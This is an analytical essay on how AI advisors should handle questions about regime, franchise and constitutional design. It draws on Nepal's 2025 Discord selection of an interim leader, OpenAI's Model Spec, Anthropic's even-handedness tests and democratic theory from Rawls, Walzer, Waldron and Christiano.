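# How AI Advisors Should Answer Questions About Constitutional and Regime Design

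## What people ask AI about forms of government

Anyone can ask general AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude about government. Many of the questions are schoolwork. Others are about who should rule a country, who should have the vote or what a new constitution should contain, and occasionally the person asking has the power to act on the answer. A model acts as an AI advisor when it responds to such questions with information, judgement or drafting help. People disagree about how an AI advisor should behave, particularly about whether it should ever take a side.

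### Nepal, September 2025

On 4 September 2025 the Nepali government of Prime Minister KP Sharma Oli blocked 26 social media platforms. Four days later, young people already angry about corruption marched on parliament, and police fired on them. Nineteen died that day. Oli resigned on 9 September, the day the parliament building burned, and the army took control. According to Green European Journal's *Online Against an Offline State*, the army chief then asked the protesters' representatives who should lead the country. They had no leader to put forward, so they took the question to Discord, a chat platform popular with video gamers, where the volunteer group Hami Nepal ran a server named Youths Against Corruption.

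Some people on the server also asked ChatGPT for potential candidates, according to a Times of London article that a reader copied into a forum thread. ChatGPT listed four: Sagar Dhakal, an engineer; Sumana Shrestha, a former education minister; Balendra "Balen" Shah, a rapper and the mayor of Kathmandu; and Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. They then asked it to compare them. In one reply, it leaned towards Karki for the interim post because she "seems likely to command trust across different groups", and suggested Shah for the longer term.

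Another prompt compared Karki with Harka Sampang, the mayor of Dharan, and this time the AI's answer depended on what Nepal wanted. The AI said Karki might be safer if the aim was a technocrat to steady the system before elections. If the aim was a symbolic shift to grassroots activism, Sampang could energise the young, though national problems might overwhelm him. So one user got something close to an endorsement, while another got a conditional recommendation, which identifies the arrangement that best serves the aim the user cares about most.

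People chose their candidate for interim prime minister on Discord. After hours of argument they had five names, and in a live vote Karki won 3,833 of 7,713 votes, just under half. Open's *Dissent is Digital* (2025) recounts that the protesters offered her name to the army chief and President Ramchandra Paudel confirmed her appointment.

The vote is well documented. Green European Journal quotes the server's archived messages, the journalist Subina Shrestha describes the session in Nieman Reports' *Nepal’s Discord Revolution and the Press* after watching a stream of it, and Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord* includes a screenshot of the result. The only evidence that ChatGPT played a part is one article in The Times. The other three accounts don't mention a chatbot in the choice of leader, and neither does *Leaderless and Logged In* (Chowdhury,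 2025), which draws on interviews with participants. The closest corroboration comes from Ayush Basyal, a protest organiser quoted in Nieman Reports' *Generation Discord*, whose team had tested memes on ChatGPT and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, to see which might catch on as slogans. Basyal's account makes the Times story more plausible, but it concerns a different use of chatbots.

News reports soon claimed more than the evidence supported. Charter 97, a Belarusian news site, reported that an artificial intelligence had chosen Karki, and The Morning Telegraph described young Nepalis "using ChatGPT to select an interim leader". Both relied on an article in The Times. Its headline made much the same claim, but its text credits the choice to Hami Nepal.

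Karki's selection can be explained without ChatGPT. Many protesters wanted Shah, who declined and endorsed Karki, as DW reported that week. Kiran Garimella, who studies online communication at Rutgers University, told Chowdhury that a core of organisers had more likely settled on a respected, neutral figure and used Discord to "stage a public spectacle of ratification". Members of Hami Nepal also told Reuters journalists Ahmed and Mukherjee that their leaders were central to the appointment. Shah did become prime minister in March 2026, after his party won 182 of 275 seats, by DW's count, but his name had appeared thousands of times on the server before the vote, so ChatGPT was far from alone in suggesting him. ChatGPT may have had no influence on events, but if The Times is right, some of the people choosing a head of government consulted it.

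### Regime, franchise and institutional design

After the Discord debate about a person, the arguments in Nepal were mostly about rules. It helps to know which rules a question is about.

A *regime* is the basic form of a government: who rules, how rulers gain and lose office, and what limits them. Nepal changed its regime in 2008, when it abolished its monarchy and became a republic.

The *franchise* is the right to vote and the rules on who has it. Austria widened its franchise in 2007 by lowering the voting age from 18 to 16. In December 2025, Nepal's interim government signed an agreement with youth groups that would, according to The Wire's *Interim Nepal Government Signs Deal With Gen Z Groups*, lower the minimum age for parliamentary candidates from 25 to 21. That would give voters more candidates to choose from but would not change the franchise.

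*Institutional design* is the choice among arrangements within a regime, such as electoral systems, courts, and presidential or parliamentary government. IANS's *Nepal moves toward constitutional amendment after breakthrough deal with Gen-Z leaders* reports that Nepal fills 60 per cent of its House of Representatives from districts where the candidate with the most votes wins, and 40 per cent by proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their share of the vote. Parliament could change the split to 50–50 and Nepal would still be a democratic republic. Some of the youth groups want a directly elected president in place of the parliamentary system, which would be a much bigger change but still one of institutional design.

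Changes to a constitution's design can add up to a change of regime. A country that keeps its elections but strips the courts, the legislature and the electoral commission of any power over the president may end up with a different regime, even if each amendment looked like a technical adjustment on its own.

### Four kinds of question

Questions about each of these subjects also differ in what it takes to answer them. "How does Germany elect its parliament?" is *factual*, because the law settles the answer and a reader can check it. Each voter casts one vote for a district candidate and one for a party, and the party vote determines each party's share of the seats. An advisor can still get this wrong. Germany changed its rules in 2023, so winning a district no longer guarantees a candidate a seat, and a model that learned mainly from older texts may describe the old system.

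"Do parliamentary systems last longer than presidential ones?" is a *comparative* question. It has a factual answer, but nobody can look it up in a statute. A researcher has to decide what counts as a system ending, collect the cases, and work out whether the countries that chose presidential systems were already poorer or more prone to coups. A sound reply describes the pattern in the evidence and explains how far to trust it.

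"Is democracy better than monarchy?" is an *evaluative* question, because "better" needs a standard. Growth figures will matter to someone who cares most about economic growth, but a person who thinks adults have a right to choose their rulers won't give up that belief on learning that a particular king has improved his country's roads. The AI may also need to clarify the question, since some countries, such as Norway, are both monarchies and democracies.

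A *practical* question asks for something to use, such as a draft constitution or a plan to change one. These tasks can be very large. Mahara and Dulal (2026) reported in the newspaper Kantipur that a task force advised Shah's government to amend 245 of the 308 articles in Nepal's constitution, and that constitutional lawyers objected that this was a rewrite presented as an amendment. An AI advisor could produce a draft of that size in an afternoon. Every clause would involve a choice, and the person who asked for the draft may not have thought about most of these choices.

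A single conversation can pass through all four kinds without anyone pointing out the change. Take term limits, which restrict how long a person can hold an office. A user might start by asking whether Nepal limits how long a prime minister can serve. It did not when the December 2025 agreement came out; IANS lists limits only for the president, the vice-president and the heads of local governments. The user then asks whether countries with term limits are better at getting rid of would-be strongmen, which requires comparing many countries. Next, the user objects that a limit takes away a leader whom most voters may want to keep. The advisor now has to address the conflict between letting a majority choose and protecting future majorities from a leader who has grown too strong to remove. Finally, the user asks the advisor to write the amendment.

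One model is the December agreement, which caps heads of government at two terms and ten years in total. Oli held the office four times between 2015 and 2025. If each appointment counts as a term, the cap would have barred him after the second. If only full terms count, which is how The Wire describes the agreement, his interrupted spells in office might never have reached the two-term limit, and he served less than ten years in total because other people governed in between. Whoever drafts the clause must choose a reading, and the right choice depends on what the limit is for, so a user who asked for a paragraph of legal text also receives an answer to the evaluative question.

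### The same words from different people

Suppose someone asks an AI, "How could our country change its term limits?" A student needs an explanation of how amendments work. A voter facing a referendum may want to know who gains if it passes. A member of a drafting committee needs wording that will survive a court challenge, and a warning about cases like Oli's. A head of government in the last year of a final term could use the same reply as a plan for staying in office.

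The advisor usually has only the text in front of it, and users can describe themselves however they like, or not at all. Some users are officials. Kantipur's *Are the MPs who are asking AI to build the country right* (2026) reports that the Nepali member of parliament Mahabir Pun told the House in May 2026 that he had asked ChatGPT about import taxes. Most people who asked "Who should be interim prime minister of Nepal?" during the week of the Discord discussion would have been idly curious, but an anonymous user of the Discord server who asked it was about to take part in the choice. Some of those users also lacked the background to judge a reply. Dridhata Silwal, a civic-technology activist who joined the discussion, told Chowdhury that participants were confused about the constitution and about what powers an interim government would have.

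### How an AI advisor differs from a human one

Governments have long hired people to advise them on constitutions, and Nepal's task force is a recent example. The cabinet appointed it in March 2026, with Asim Shah, the prime minister's political adviser, as coordinator. By its own count, it held 22 formal meetings, consulted 184 experts and gathered more than 44,000 suggestions online before delivering its report in July, according to Kantipur's news story on the handover (2026). Nepalis knew whom to argue with about the report, and did so. By September the effort had stalled because the parties could not agree, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Constitution review mired in political debate as parties fail to agree* (2026).

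A widely used AI model can advise millions of people at once, so its biases can reach further than any human consultant's have. A human expert who favors retired judges as caretaker leaders might influence one or two countries in a career, while a model with the same bias can favor them in every country that needs a caretaker leader, in conversations that nobody else sees. The effect need not be uniform, because replies vary with the wording of the prompt, as the two answers about Karki did.

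The model also has no stake in the outcome, so it avoids some conflicts of interest. Asim Shah was advising on rules that would bind his own employer, whereas ChatGPT had no prospect of a ministerial post. But people who must live under a constitution have a reason to care whether it works, and a chatbot lacks that reason. "We have to go back and live there," Dikysha Koirala, a Nepali student in Delhi, told The Times.

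The Discord voters in Nepal had doubtful standing. They cast fewer than 8,000 votes in a country with nearly 19 million registered voters, and the constitutional lawyer Gupta (2025), in *The Birth of Modern Democracy at a Constitutional Cost*, argued that Nepalis exercise their sovereign power through the constitution they enacted, "not through a digital poll". Gagan Thapa, general secretary of the Nepali Congress party, also complained that the new government had come about unconstitutionally, The Nation (2025) reported. Nobody appointed ChatGPT, either. People use a chatbot because it is on their phones, whereas a cabinet chooses its advisers and can defend that choice before parliament.

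The company that makes a model can also change how it tends to answer, through further training or by altering the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, and users may have no way of noticing. The company may have commercial or political interests even if the model has none. Garimella worried that Nepal had let a US company's infrastructure, Discord, mediate a fragile political moment. That worry applies at least as strongly to a product that writes the arguments as well as carrying them. Outside pressure can sway a human adviser too, but pressure on an AI company could change the advice given to users in many countries at once.

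### Three views of how to answer

*Neutrality* is the view that the advisor should present the serious positions fairly and endorse none of them. A neutral advisor asked about Nepal's interim leader would set out the case for each candidate without saying "I would lean towards" any of them.

*Democratic deference* is the view that the advisor should treat self-government as its starting point and leave constitutional choices to the people bound by them. The advisor could explain what an interim government may lawfully do and help Nepalis organise a fair decision, but it would leave the decision to them.

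*Honest analysis* is the view that the advisor should state the conclusion it finds best supported and how confident it is, even if that conclusion is unwelcome. If the reasons favoured Karki, the advisor would name her, say how sure it was, and explain what might change its answer.

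## The case for neutrality

People who want an AI advisor to stay neutral about forms of government usually start with its reach, since even a slight lean could push millions of users the same way. People who share the lean also have reason to object, because the company behind the model could reverse it next year.

*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a one-week sample of 250,000 conversations. About 5.75 per cent of US conversations on the consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about one in 10,000 asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the political share on Election Day at about 10 per cent. Most users wanted information, such as how to register, but they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them choose in judicial races and on ballot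 measures. US states usually put constitutional amendments to their voters as ballot measures, so a model's lean could matter in these votes.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, also cite studies in which politically biased models influenced users' opinions and decisions, in some cases even when the users knew about the bias. Despite their title, they think neutrality is worth pursuing because it leaves people free to make up their own minds and suits questions on which reasonable people disagree and nobody can be sure who is right. They also point out that other institutions serving the public try to be neutral, including the University of Chicago, whose Kalven Committee argued in 1967 that the university should not take collective political positions. The comparison is limited, because Chicago's neutrality was meant to leave its professors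 free to argue with one another, and a chatbot has no similar group of members whose debate neutrality would protect.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants ChatGPT and its other models to behave, includes a version of neutrality. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that one of its main reasons for having the Spec is to keep control of AI from ending up with a few people. The rules below come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later editions from December 2025 and August 2026, and the summaries of changes don't mention the rules on objectivity. The Spec is an aim that models can fall short of. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call it a "north star" and present tests of how closely models follow it.

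OpenAI starts from the rule that the assistant must never steer users towards an agenda of its own, because it considers forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy". OpenAI counts leaving out viewpoints and refusing controversial topics as steering.

By default, the assistant takes what OpenAI calls an objective point of view. It should follow the evidence when a user asks whether the Earth is flat, but when a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. Where views conflict, it should give the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention according to their "level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI's sample answer on raising taxes for the wealthy lists revenue and fairness as arguments in favor and lost investment and capital flight as arguments against, without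 reaching a verdict.

OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations. If a user asks whether slavery should be legal or genocide is justified, the assistant should clearly state that they are wrong. It should also answer plainly, "without resorting to false neutrality", when there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, as in OpenAI's example of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. False neutrality means presenting a question as balanced when argument or evidence clearly favours one answer. For example, North Korea's official name includes the word "Democratic", but a model that gave two sides on whether the country is a democracy would mislead the user. Even in clear cases, OpenAI does not want the assistant to campaign.

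Under the heading "No topic is off limits", OpenAI says that refusing to discuss a polarising subject "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". It gives two examples of bad answers to a question about Tiananmen Square. One is a flat refusal, and the other describes the founding of the People's Republic, the monuments and the large gatherings but omits the 1989 massacre. An advisor could do the same with a constitution by describing the articles on elections accurately without mentioning that the ruling party picks the candidates.

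OpenAI admits that its approach may be controversial, because the assistant may stay neutral on matters that some people find morally wrong. It answers that an assistant's job is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

### A council of elders and a dictator

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what a jirga is and whether Afghans still use them. A jirga is a traditional council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains that jirgas settle disputes under customary law, that people value them where courts are hard to reach, and that some rulings have drawn criticism for conflicting with national law or human rights standards. The rejected answer adds that jirgas "should likely be supplanted by modern courts". Jirgas also matter to constitutional design because a national one, called a loya jirga, adopted Afghanistan's constitution in January 2004.

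The rejected answer is easy to fault because it gives a verdict when the user asked for a description. The example doesn't show how the assistant should answer if the user then asks whether courts should replace jirgas. Village jirgas have usually excluded women, and some have settled feuds by giving a girl in marriage, a practice called *baad*. If forced marriage falls under OpenAI's exception for rights violations, the assistant should call it wrong. Saying only that "some rulings have drawn criticism" would then be false neutrality.

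Another user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. OpenAI wants the assistant to write it because users are allowed to request arguments for any point on a spectrum of opinion. The approved answer introduces a list of aspects of Stalin's rule that "could be seen as effective", starting with industrialisation. It also notes that the regime killed millions through forced collectivisation, purges and the gulag. The rejected answer refuses because of these same deaths, which it describes in almost the same words.

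So a student can get a good argument for a position the model would not endorse, which is useful to anyone preparing for a debate or trying to understand why people supported a dictator. But the approved answer isn't neutral about Stalin, because it includes a moral caveat. When OpenAI's imaginary user asks for an argument that cities should ban buildings over three storeys, the assistant supplies it without any warning about the other side. The decision to treat these requests differently is easy to defend, but it is a political judgement, and someone has to make the same judgement about every regime between those two cases.

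Outside companies can also change the default. OpenAI lets developers who build products on its models tell the assistant to argue one side, and it acknowledges that users may not know this has happened. In one of its examples, the assistant opposes affirmative action on a developer's instructions. OpenAI does not allow third parties to bias the assistant where users expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT itself, and it forbids some kinds of deliberate deception. Still, a royal court could presumably commission an AI civics tutor that favours monarchy, and pupils might assume it was neutral.

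### Is democracy better than monarchy?

OpenAI's passages on objectivity contain no example of this kind. Under the closest rule, the one for moral questions, the assistant would describe both systems and take no side. That works well if the user is thinking of a democratic monarchy such as Norway or Britain. People can disagree about whether a hereditary head of state unites a country or insults its citizens, and no one loses their vote whichever view prevails.

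Saudi Arabia is a harder case because the king governs and the public cannot vote him out. Article 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that the will of the people shall be the basis of government authority, expressed in genuine elections with universal and equal suffrage. If this right is fundamental in OpenAI's sense, the assistant should say that absolute monarchy violates it. However, the wording does not make clear how far the exception extends, and OpenAI may have meant it to cover only abuses as grave as slavery and genocide, which are much worse than the lack of an election.

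The rule about proportion doesn't settle the question either. A view can do well on acceptance and badly on evidence, or the reverse. It's also unclear whose acceptance counts. If the assistant goes by opinion in the user's own country, it will give monarchy more room in Riyadh than in Oslo. Where criticising the king can lead to prison, opinion polls and newspapers will overstate how many people accept him, so a model that weighs views by apparent acceptance could present the results of censorship as public opinion.

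A test by Fisher and colleagues shows how models have handled this boundary. They turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration into questions, which they judged a model should answer directly, without balancing viewpoints. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 64.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8 per cent of its replies and avoided the question in another 16.7 per cent. These models are old now, and the scoring was rough because GPT-4o labelled the replies and a check of small samples by two people found 75 per cent agreement. Still, the test did find models balancing viewpoints on questions that, by the researchers' standard, called for direct answers.

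### Measuring even-handedness

Anthropic tests its models for political even-handedness and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing ideological perspectives, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. Another Claude model grades the replies on whether both prompts in a pair got answers of similar depth and quality, whether the replies acknowledged other views, and how often the tested model refused.

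With its standard instructions, Opus 4.8 was about as even-handed as its predecessor, Opus 4.7. It acknowledged opposing views more often and refused least of the three models tested.

Anthropic's newer *System Card* (September 2026) gives more precise figures for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Without any standing instructions, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent for even-handedness, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5, and its refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. Most of the improvement came on requests to persuade the user of a position and requests for funny stories that argue a political point. On Anthropic's own app, where the standing instructions also tell the model to treat viewpoints even-handedly, Fable 5.1 performed much like other recent Claude models.

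These scores are good evidence that Claude doesn't write a passionate essay for one party and a half-hearted one for the other, but they don't measure whether the two sides deserved equal treatment. A model that wrote equally good essays for and against letting women vote would get full marks. Anthropic also gives no separate score for questions about regimes, so the average could be high even if Claude leans to one side on those questions. Researchers have measured that kind of lean in other ways. And because the grader is itself a Claude model, it may not detect a slant it shares with the model it is grading.

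### Rawls and the limits of reasonable disagreement

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of political neutrality in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Rawls argued that free people will never all agree on one religion or philosophy, even when they reason carefully and in good faith, because evidence on hard questions is mixed, people weigh it differently, and their lives have taught them different things. But they all live under the same laws, which the state enforces. Rawls concluded that when constitutional basics are at stake, people should justify their decisions with reasons that others can accept as free and equal citizens. He called this *public reason*. Under this standard, a judge can strike down a law because it denies some citizens equal liberty, but not because it conflicts with the judge's religion.

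Public reason doesn't obviously apply to a chatbot. Rawls aimed it mainly at people who hold or seek political power, such as judges, legislators and candidates. Churches, universities and clubs could still argue from their own beliefs. A chatbot can't pass a law or send anyone to jail, so it looks more like a university than a court. Fisher and colleagues still think the principles carry over to AI developers. The best reason to agree with them is that a chatbot talks to more people at once than any university ever has.

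Rawls's argument for neutrality does not cover every choice of regime. He asked the state to be neutral only between reasonable views, and he counted people as reasonable only if they were willing to live with others on fair terms as equals. Catholics, Muslims and atheists can all meet that condition. Someone who believes that one family is entitled to rule everyone else without their consent cannot, or at least not while acting on that belief. Rawls's neutrality therefore takes constitutional democracy for granted. It can justify a neutral answer on whether Nepal should have a directly elected president, because both sides accept that Nepalis are political equals, but not an answer that presents democracy and absolute monarchy as evenly matched.

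In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls describes an imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan, whose rulers consult every group in society and respect basic human rights but don't answer to voters in free elections. He thought that liberal countries should treat Kazanistan with respect and not pressure it to change, though he also thought that constitutional democracy was better. An advisor that followed him would be polite about a jirga and would not lecture a Saudi user who asked for a description of the royal succession. But if the user asked which system was better, nothing in Rawls would require the advisor to withhold its judgement.

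Defenders of neutrality can make a practical argument. A model that condemns monarchy may lose its licence to operate in a monarchy, and people there would then lose a source that could have explained how elections work elsewhere. This is a serious argument, especially for users with few other sources, but its strength depends on what the company gives up to stay in the market. If the model has to evade questions about Tiananmen Square, users lose the information that made the chatbot worth having.

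### Can a model be neutral at all?

Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be fully neutral. Neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everybody shares. Being a moderate is also a political position, and staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. No one could confirm that a model was neutral, because the effects of its answers are uncertain and the intentions behind its design are hard to know. They add that models learn from biased text and human ratings, and that because replies vary at random, a model could be neutral on average and still give a particular user a slanted answer.

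They argue that developers can still get closer to neutrality, and they describe eight ways to do so. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Four of the methods apply to a single reply, three to a whole system and one to all the AI models on offer. The table shows how each would work for the question about monarchy.

| Technique | What the user would get | Main drawback |
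|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Withholds information the user may need |
| Avoidance | A related fact, such as how many monarchies exist | Frustrates the user and can still hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | The case for each system | Can make weak views look as credible as strong ones |
| Output transparency | A verdict labelled as one-sided | The verdict can still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer in Riyadh and Oslo | Ignores what a particular user needs |
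| Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches the user's own politics | Reinforces what the user already believes |
| System transparency | Published information on the model's biases | Reveals the biases without removing them |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of models with different leanings | Contradictory answers, and some unsafe models |

OpenAI's default is closest to reasonable pluralism. Its rule that no topic is off limits excludes refusal because, as Fisher and colleagues argue, silence favours the side that is already dominant. Some of the other techniques are hardly neutral on questions about regimes. Under reflective neutrality, a model would tell a monarchist that monarchy is better and a republican that it is worse. Neutrality through diversity is formally defined as different models' answers to the same question varying by more than a set amount, so launching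 a chatbot that praises dictatorship would make the market more neutral by that measure.

Neutrality can be worth aiming for even if full neutrality is impossible. No judge is perfectly impartial, but people still have good reason to prefer one who tries to be. Fisher and colleagues concede that a narrower kind of neutrality may be achievable, in which the reasons for a rule don't depend on any one idea of the good life, provided that everyone admits it rests on values such as tolerance. Success is also easier to confirm than they suggest. Anthropic's paired prompts compare what a model does when the politics of a request are reversed, so no one has to trace effects or infer intentions.

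Their argument is a stronger objection to supposedly value-free neutrality. Someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and for questions about regimes that decision largely determines the answer. An advisor that lists democracy, constitutional monarchy and one-party rule as the serious options has already dismissed theocracy and military government. It may be right to do so, but it should give the user a reason other than its own neutrality.

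### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government has its own definition of neutrality. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty where information is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions or test results, which is close to what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency.

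The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. Supporters saw that as removing a bias and opponents saw it as adding one, as Fisher and colleagues would predict. The two principles can also diverge on questions about government. "Did this country's last election meet international standards?" is a factual question, and truth-seeking requires a straight answer even if one party hates it. But whether elected government is better than hereditary rule is ideological in any ordinary sense of the word. Read strictly, the order would stop a developer from training a federal chatbot to agree with the Declaration of Independence that governments get their just powers from the consent of the governed.

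The legal objection comes from the First Amendment, which bars the government from restricting speech because of the views it expresses. Fisher and colleagues note that it protects companies as well as individuals, and that the Supreme Court treated content moderation decisions as protected speech in the NetChoice litigation of 2024. The majority wrote that it was not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. A law requiring every chatbot to be neutral would conflict with that principle. It is less clear whether a model's replies count as the company's speech, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that they do at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI.

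The executive order is easier to defend legally than such a law, because a government has wide, though not unlimited, freedom to choose what it buys. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive federal money for fighting HIV, because the condition reached beyond the funded programme. Conditions on federal AI contracts could do the same. Unless a vendor trains a separate version for the government, a change it makes to win a contract will also alter the answers everyone else gets. An administration could then influence how a chatbot explains the limits of presidential power to voters, without Congress passing a law on the subject.

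## The case for deferring to democratic legitimacy

Under democratic deference, an AI advisor could be confident that Nepal would do better with a directly elected president and still decline to push for one, because it has no standing to make a choice that belongs to Nepalis. This reason would hold even if there were only one good answer, whereas a neutral advisor holds back because reasonable people disagree about the answer.

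### Two claims that can conflict

Democratic deference combines two claims. One is that democracy is better than its rivals, so an advisor can take self-government as its starting point. The other is that the people who will live under a constitution should choose it, whatever the advisor thinks of their choice. People often treat these as one claim because they usually lead to the same advice. An advisor that accepts both will tell a user in a dictatorship that elections would be an improvement and will leave citizens to choose between a president and a prime minister.

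The claim that democracy is better than monarchy can conflict with the claim that a people should choose its own constitution, as it did in Liechtenstein. In 2003 Prince Hans-Adam II proposed constitutional changes that, among other things, let him dismiss the government, and he said he would move to Austria if voters refused. About 64 per cent voted for the changes. Anyone who thinks democracy is better than monarchy has a reason to regret that result, but Liechtensteiners chose it in a free vote.

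The conflict is sharper if a majority wants to stop holding elections. Opposing the plan means overriding the people's choice, but if the plan goes ahead, the people never get to choose again, including those who voted against it and those who were too young to vote. An advisor can't tell whether such a vote deserves deference without knowing why a people's choice deserves deference at all.

### Constituent power

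Constitutional theorists call a people's authority to give itself a constitution *constituent power*. They distinguish it from the powers that a constitution grants, such as a parliament's power to pass laws. Because a parliament's powers come from the constitution, it can't use them to replace that constitution.

American colonists had a practical reason for drawing this line. Reader Supported News' *How We the People Lost Control of Our Lives* recounts that 4,000 Philadelphians turned out in May 1776 to celebrate a resolution calling for a constitutional convention. The Pennsylvania Journal printed a dialogue in which one speaker asks who ought to form a new constitution, and the other replies, "The people." The second speaker explains that the officers of the old government were unfit to do it because bodies of men have "the same selfish attachments as individuals" and would claim powers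 for themselves.

Constitutional lawyers in Nepal objected that the task force's amendments amounted to a rewrite. An elected constituent assembly adopted the country's constitution in 2015. Parliament may amend it, but the power to amend doesn't authorise changes that effectively create a new constitution.

Constituent power also explains why a very good draft can lack authority. *Who Authorizes the Authorizers*, a note in the Texas Law Review about the US Constitution, rejects the idea that a constitution's philosophical virtues can make it legitimate, and doubts that passive public acceptance is enough. By that standard, if an AI wrote a flawless constitution and a government imposed it on a population that didn't complain, it would still lack authority until the people adopted it.

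### Why being right is not enough

In *Philosophy and Democracy*, Walzer (1981) granted that philosophers might discover objective truths about politics. He concluded that such knowledge would give them no special right to rule.

Walzer, following Rousseau, argues that the people's claim to rule rests on who they are rather than on what they know. They must obey the law, and it can bind them as free men and women only if they also make it. So the people can have a right to make a wrong decision. A critic can tell them that their tax system is unjust, but until the critic persuades them, a democrat has to agree that the system they chose should take effect.

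Walzer illustrates this with two buttons on a desk, A and B, which put opposite policies into effect. The person at the desk has thought hard and concluded that A is right. Walzer says that this person must still wait for the people to decide and then press whichever button they choose. Believing that A is right was a good reason to argue for it before the vote, but not to impose it. Walzer distinguishes *validating* a principle, which a philosopher can do by reasoning about it alone, from *authorising* it, which only citizens can do.

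An AI model that drafts constitutional text has something close to the two buttons. A model asked for a term limit could decide whether interrupted terms count, without the drafting committee noticing. On Walzer's view, it should show the committee both versions and let the members choose, even if it is right about which is better.

Walzer also worried that philosophers would make every country the same. He imagined a dozen philosopher kings, all guided by the same truth, whose governments would differ only in adjustments for geography. Citizens have reasons to resist this. They value institutions that grew out of their own bargains and struggles, much as a person may prefer a familiar possession to a better new one, and they value being able to keep bargaining. When drafters in many countries consult the same few chatbots, their constitutions could converge even if nobody orders it. But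 Walzer admits that the value of variety is uncertain. Some local traditions deserve to end, and the people they harm may welcome an outsider's opinion.

### An equal say when people disagree

Walzer's argument applies even if somebody knows the right answer. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from the problem that people don't agree on who that person is. They disagree about justice itself, so they can't choose a decision-maker by asking who would decide most justly. Majority voting gives each person's view the same weight, which Waldron considers "a way of respecting persons" (quoted in Eisgruber 2002, *Democracy and Disagreement*).

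Waldron used this argument against letting courts settle basic questions of rights. Thomas Nagel explained the reasoning in his review of Waldron's *The Dignity of Legislation* for the London Review of Books. Since there is no consensus on basic principles, it is better to argue them out in a large representative body than in a small, selective one like the US Supreme Court. The justices disagree too, and often decide cases by five votes to four.

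Waldron imagines a citizen on the losing side who asks why these particular people got to decide, and why her own view did not count for more. A reasonably fair parliament can answer that she had an equal vote in choosing its members, and that they had equal votes on the decision. Nobody could give her that answer if an AI model had decided.

Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, develops a similar idea, which he calls *public equality*. It requires a society to treat its members as equals in a way they can all see. When members disagree about law and policy, the society can do this by giving each of them an equal say. People without a say have to rely on the judgement of others, who are prone to bias, and they can see that their society ranks them lower. Christiano thinks public equality also requires liberal rights, such as freedom of conscience and expression,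 and a minimum income or its equivalent.

Not everyone accepts that an equal say has this significance. Christiano has written that disobeying a democratic law means treating oneself "like a god or the others like children". In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Judgments of Superiority* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan, a critic of democracy, responds that this is a semiotic argument because it depends on what disobedience expresses. He doubts that such messages can justify a form of government. If democracy produced much worse laws than some alternative, the people suffering under those laws might not care what the voting system expressed. Christiano partly agrees, since he thinks the case for democracy could fail if democracy led to a great deal of severe injustice and another system would do much better.

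### When a majority votes to end democracy

Walzer and Christiano both deny that a majority can abolish democracy by voting. Walzer argues that the people have a right to act wrongly only if they leave future decisions open, so they can't give up their own right to decide later or take it away from some group among them. If people are entitled to make the laws because they must obey them, next year's citizens are as entitled to make them as this year's.

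Christiano argues that an equal say is valuable in itself, but only under certain conditions. A majority decision normally has authority because it treats people as equals, but it loses that authority if it violates the core of their democratic or liberal rights. Similarly, a person's pleasure is usually good in itself, but many would say that a sadist's pleasure is worth nothing.

Corey Brettschneider, a critic of Christiano, argues that a majority decision that violates a right keeps some democratic weight, but that the violated right outweighs it. Christiano replies with the case of a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If majority decisions always carried weight, this one might well outweigh such a limited loss to one person. Yet the decision seems plainly invalid, which is easier to explain if it had no authority to begin with. A vote to end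 all elections would likewise bar every citizen from voting.

An advisor can use their arguments to tell the hard cases apart. Liechtenstein's 2003 constitutional changes included a procedure for citizens to abolish the monarchy by vote, and parliamentary elections continued. Voters could still change their minds, and in 2012 they rejected a proposal to limit the prince's veto. An advisor could think they were mistaken and still treat the decision as theirs. But if a majority voted to cancel all future elections, the advisor could say plainly that the vote did not bind anyone who later wanted an election.

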